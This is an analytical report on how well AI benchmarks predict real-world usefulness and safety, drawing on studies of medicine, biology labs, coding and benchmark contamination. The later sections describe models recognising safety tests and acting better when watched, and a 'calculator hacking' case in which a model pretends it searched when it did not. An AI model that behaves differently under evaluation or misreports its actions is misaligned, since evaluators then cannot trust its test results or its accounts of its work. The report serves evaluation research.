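The RLI is closer to paid work than most benchmarks, but it leaves out projects that involve talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both GDPval and the RLI are well defined and relatively self-contained. Brand and Burnham expect higher-scoring models to be more useful, but they don't expect the scores to show that a model could take over a whole job. A model can do worse when it has to work out the context for itself, as GPT-5 did on GDPval's shortened prompts.

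Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to find the context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index, so a top score on that index did not mean a model could do this work unaided.

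The 65 percent is an average mark for meeting a list of requirements, not the share of tasks a model completed acceptably. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements could save a colleague hours, or it could take longer to fix than to redo from scratch. The tasks also come from one research organisation, whose work may differ from a bank's or a builder's.

Even a perfect measure of how many freelance projects AI can complete would not predict demand for freelance work. A 41 percent automation rate does not mean that clients will hire 41 percent fewer freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

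### Patients who ask a model for advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when people consult a model. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to respond as if they had it. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

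The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

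The figure fell by about 26 percentage points between the first and second rows, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The figure fell by at least another 34 points because participants left the model's correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of those were right, so participants had to work out which to believe.

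People without a model did better. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with one.

The fall from about 95 to under 35 percent may exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. Scores for choosing an action avoid this problem because everyone gave a single answer. The models alone chose the right action 56.3 percent of the time on average, while participants using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time. That gap of roughly 12 points is much smaller, but participants using a model still did about the same as the control group.

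The team then tested whether a standard benchmark could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's score on a condition with its users' results for that condition. The scores and user results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the benchmark while its users succeeded less than 20 percent of the time.

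This is strong evidence that MedQA overstated how well people would do with these models. It is weaker evidence about whether a higher-scoring model would serve people better, because the study had only three models and most of the variation was between conditions. Some conditions also had few questions, such as tinnitus with six, and noise in such small samples can hide a real relationship.

Simulated users were not a good substitute for people either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it chose the right action 57.3 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, both higher rates than real participants achieved. Its results also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right action in all ten trials or in none.

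Bean, Payne and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether users will benefit. A model that asked better questions might recover much of the information participants left out. It would also have to explain which of its suggestions to take seriously. MedQA tests neither skill, because each question already contains the relevant facts and a list of possible answers.

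### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, which raises the concern that they could help an untrained person make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give novices this kind of help in a laboratory, using tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

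Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 and had to choose their own methods and materials. The models were the leading ones at the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

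Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase, so they do not show that the models were useless. A trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the completion rate more than half the time.

Other results suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without (p = 0.059). The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined results from all the tasks and estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.6).

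The conversations may explain why high benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. A written benchmark can't test whether a novice will handle the cells properly.

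The trial therefore gives some reassurance about mid-2025 models but not late-2026 ones. It also treated access to several models as a single condition, so it cannot show whether the models with higher biology scores helped more.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A benchmark usually reports an average, but a user who hands over a recurring job may need the model to get it right every time. Suppose one agent has a 70 percent chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on 70 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both score 70 percent. A firm could give the second agent the tasks it can do and keep the others for its staff. The first agent would have only a 17 percent chance of completing a weekly task successfully five weeks in a row.

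Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of reliability improved only marginally. That measure combines how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with changes such as a reworded request, and how well it predicts its own failures. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

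Some of the agents' apparent unreliability came from errors in the test. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, faulty scoring made agents look overconfident when they were confident and correct. After the researchers removed tasks with known errors, nearly every agent looked better at predicting its own failures.

### Do programmers work faster?

METR's 2025 trial measured an outcome that no coding benchmark includes, the time an experienced developer takes to finish a task. Open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Few people expected a slowdown, because leading models could then solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

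METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. For those ten, tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 75, or by 25 percent. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured total falls only from 60 hours to 55, or by 8 percent. METR had also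 cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimates.

More recent evidence suggests the same thing but has its own weaknesses. Participants in a METR (2026) survey believed AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Their retrospective estimate for March 2025 was 1.3, although the first trial was measuring a slowdown at about that time. Both results could be right, since the groups and measures differ, but people may also overestimate how much AI helped them.

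Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor to OpenAI's Codex software produced more than an experienced developer could write in 24 hours without AI, based on time estimates from AI models.

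The gap between models' coding scores and their usefulness to programmers has probably narrowed since early 2025. This is consistent with higher scores predicting better results, but the tools around the models and people's skill in using them also improved over that period and may explain the change. A firm therefore can't use the trend to predict whether the higher-scoring of two current models would make its programmers faster.

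### What a convincing validation would look like

The studies above mostly measured, for a few models, how far results in use fell short of benchmark scores. A stronger test would use benchmark scores to predict results for many models, and record the predictions before anyone knew the results. Bean, Payne and colleagues preregistered their participant trial but added the comparison with MedQA later.

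Recording the predictions first prevents researchers from picking a benchmark that happens to fit. If someone checks 40 benchmarks that have no relation to an outcome, about two will show a statistically significant correlation by chance.

For coding, evaluators could choose 20 models released within the same six months, including several close rivals. They would publish a forecast of the share of each model's repairs that maintainers will accept, such as 45 percent. Software projects would then assign each new request to a randomly chosen model. Maintainers would review the repairs without knowing which model wrote them and could ask for changes as usual. With 100 requests per model, each acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The study would need 2,000 reviews, or 1,000 hours of skilled work at half an hour per review, which helps explain why such studies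 are rare.

Supporters of all four views could enter forecasts. One could use a benchmark built around a definition of coding ability, another a random sample of the projects' past requests, and a third an index of many benchmarks. Someone who trusts only rankings could predict the models' order without giving percentages. Evaluators would compare the forecasts by their average error and by how many pairs of models they put in the right order. They should also include a forecast based only on release dates. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so a benchmark adds little if its forecast is no more accurate than that one.

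This design would show which model does the work best, but not how much time it saves. Some developers would have to work without AI to measure that. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to work without it. It is also considering experiments in which everyone gets the same tasks, so that nobody can hold back tasks that suit AI.

Evaluators can't wait for someone to make a virus before testing whether benchmark scores predict dangerous abilities. They could assign novices to models with different biology scores in a safe trial like the one by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, forecast beforehand how many steps the novices will complete, and repeat the trial as models improve.

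## Does a proxy stay valid when models are trained towards it or recognise it?

A benchmark can match its target when it is released and stop matching later, even if its questions never change. Suppose the firm with the expense claims publishes its test. The answers might end up in a model's training data, so that the model reproduces the payments instead of working them out. A developer who never sees the answers might still train a model on thousands of similar claims. Or a model might recognise the test and behave differently than it would with real claims. These three problems need different checks.

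### Leaked answers

Contamination raises a score in a simple way. If a model has seen the answers to a share $c$ of the items, gets a fraction $q$ of those right and would get a fraction $p$ of the items right without help, its expected score is

$$S = (1 - c)\,p + c\,q$$

A model that could solve 60 percent of the tasks by itself but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them would score 68 percent.

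Developers can search their training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The last of these checks is necessary because matching strings of text misses paraphrased items, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so they have to look for signs in the model's output that it has memorised test items.

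### The life of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench (2023), drawn from 12 public software projects, included some impossible tasks, which made models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers checked 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. That removed 68.3 percent of the checked tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some tasks in training, because the projects were public.

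SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of progress in coding, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
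|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the task never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most 83.6 percent, which is only 2.7 percentage points above the best published score at the time, 80.9 percent.

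GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. One of them required an `edit_only` option, which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django project had added this option in about version 4.1. It could have learned that from the release notes without seeing the test's answer, but a programmer who worked on the fault at the time would not have had those notes.

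OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave the details of one repair from only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, so it can't support OpenAI's stronger conclusion that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. To estimate the effect, someone could write new tasks from the same 12 projects, using only faults reported after the models' training ended, and compare the models' scores on the old and new tasks.

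OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Engineers judged 249 of the tasks broken, and AI agents, with a human check, found 200. Some of the faults could raise scores, because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Searching those models' training data would not have revealed the copying, because they found the solutions during the test.

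In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

### Training on the kind of task tested

Training can prepare a model for a benchmark and raise its score without including any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish such preparation from contamination and do not regard it as cheating. Examples include adding practice questions in the test's format to the training data and choosing training data by how much it raises benchmark scores.

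"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention training on data relevant to benchmark tasks. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Every model then received the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and both leads shrank to half a point.

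Another experiment helps to rule out memorised answers as the main cause. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model on which of several answers it rates as the most likely continuation of the text. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, a lead of 11 to 12 points appeared on the same questions. Switching MMLU to the continuation format nearly eliminated the newer models' lead there. So the newer models were mainly better at answering lettered multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

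The comparison shows that a score can reflect both knowledge of a subject and practice with the test's format. It does not show that progress was an illusion, because the models are now old and the comparison held computing power fixed. Newer models trained with more computing power could still be much better. Zhang and colleagues later based their train-before-test study on the same remedy.

Whether such training damages a proxy depends on how well the test covers its target. Suppose a developer trains a model on typed expense problems until its accuracy on them rises from 80 to 95 percent, but the skill carries over only to tidy claims, which make up a fifth of the firm's real claims. The benchmark score rises by 15 points, while accuracy on real claims rises by only 3, from 48 to 51 percent. A test with the same mix of claims as the firm's would also have shown a gain of 3 points, so the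 firm would have no reason to object to the training.

### Comparing two forms of GDPval

If developers train towards a public test, their models should score lower on hidden tasks of the same kind than on the public ones. Mercor has added its own tasks to GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, and lists scores on both the original and extended versions.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's version | Drop |
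|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

The drops could mean that developers had trained towards the public tasks, or that Mercor wrote harder tasks or graded them more strictly. Even researchers who carefully tried to collect ImageNet a second time ended up with harder images by accident.

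Fable 5 ranks last on the public form and first on Mercor's. The order would stay the same if the new tasks were just harder for every model in the same way, but they might also call for different skills, and Fable 5 might be better at those. The other four models are within 1.5 points of one another on the public form, which is too close to rank them if the scores come from GDPval's 220 public tasks.

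Mercor's commercial interest matters here too, since a large drop makes public tests look unreliable and private ones, like those it sells, look valuable.

Older models could help separate the explanations. A model from before GDPval's release in 2025 can't have trained on its public tasks, so any drop in its score must come from the new tasks or their grading. Suppose such a model falls from 50 percent on the public tasks to 27 percent on the new ones. That is a difference in difficulty of 1 unit on the item response theory scale, which would lower a newer model from 86 to 69 percent. If the newer model scored 62 percent, the other 7 points would need a different explanation, such as training towards the public tasks. Human experts could also do both sets of tasks, with graders who don't know which set each piece of work belongs to.

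The cleanest way to measure the effect of publication is to write all the tasks before release, split them at random, publish one half and hide the other. The halves start out equally hard, apart from chance, so a gap in scores that opens later must come from publication. OpenAI holds 1,100 private GDPval tasks that experts wrote by the same process as the public ones. If it chose the public tasks at random within each occupation, it could run this comparison now.

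### Renewing tests and hiding them

One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra describes, collects dated coding problems, so evaluators can limit a test to problems that appeared after the model's training ended. This works best for subjects with a steady supply of new problems and answers that a program can check. A benchmark that depends on renewal may therefore leave out tasks that take experts weeks to write and grade. Each new set may also be harder or easier than the last, so evaluators have to run some of the same models on both sets to tell progress from a change in difficulty.

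The other remedy is to keep the questions secret, as NIST (2026) does in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026. Organisations give NIST unpublished data and a task to perform on it, and developers volunteer their models for testing. NIST will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos (NIST, *FAQs*), and results from one model. NIST hopes for hundreds of tests.

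Secrecy limits coverage at first, because NIST can test only what someone offers and will choose early tests partly by how easy they are to add. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outside engineers could read the tests in SWE-bench Verified and see that they required an unstated function name, but only the people who run a hidden test can check it for such errors.

Developers can adapt to a hidden test without seeing its questions. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same hidden test as a route of contamination. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden test of 200 items, where each version has a true accuracy of 70 percent and their errors are independent. The typical error in each score is 3.2 points, so the best of the 20 can be expected to score about 76 percent by luck alone. The gain would be smaller for similar versions, because they make similar mistakes.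 The evaluator can limit submissions or retest the best version on a second hidden set.

Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail, including what reviewers found, what requirements the tests leave unstated, and how the builders checked for leaks. Evaluators could also combine the two remedies by hiding questions while they are in use and publishing them once they are retired. Outsiders would then find the faults, but only after the questions were retired. Neither remedy stops a developer from training on similar tasks, so hidden tests still need to cover what they are meant to measure well.

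### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests are meant to show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, so they can also mislead if the model recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real conversations but in only 0.1 percent of conversations it takes for tests. If it recognises 90 percent of test conversations, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.29 percent, about a seventh of the true one. Tests can also overstate the rate, if a model misbehaves because it believes its actions have no real consequences.

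*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to arise naturally. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 76 to 89 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

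These figures measure an ability that a model may not use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness was measured. Some evaluators count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than earlier models. But Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always voice its awareness, so counting mentions underestimates how often models are aware.

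*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

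1. They draw a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model counts known kinds.
4. After release, they repeat the count on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

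This narrows the gap to deployment because the random sample contains ordinary requests in their usual proportions, much as Trace2Eval's sample does for coding, and lacks the usual signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 percent of real ones and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of ordinary tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent.

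In that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, but a new model tested before release has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that how much a conversation looks like a test depends partly on which model wrote it, and that this effect remained after another model rewrote the end. A new model might therefore recognise the simulation more easily than GPT-5.2 did.

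The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They beat that assumption mainly where rates changed a lot.

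The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real set-ups. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real set-up, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

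Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original code and records of past responses. Another model, shown a real and a simulated run side by side, picked the simulated one as real 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

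Outside evaluators can't sample OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and were far worse for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, which older chats rarely involve. So outsiders can't repeat the most realistic safety test unless developers find a way to share recent data without exposing their users.

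### Situations that have not yet arisen

A larger sample of past conversations would catch rarer failures, but it can't include uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can control a laboratory robot and the old one couldn't, no earlier conversation will show what the new model does with the robot.

Developers can add tests after something goes wrong. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. Improvement on those tests coincided with safer behaviour in later use. But this method requires failures to happen first, which is not acceptable for the most serious risks.

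For those risks, evaluators have to invent the situation, and models often recognise invented situations. As a partial check, an evaluator with access to a model's internals could run the same scenario with and without weakening the internal signals linked to recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or weakened these signals. If the model behaves worse with the signals weakened, its ordinary test results were probably too favourable. If nothing changes, the model may not have been adjusting its behaviour, or the researchers may have missed the signal that matters.
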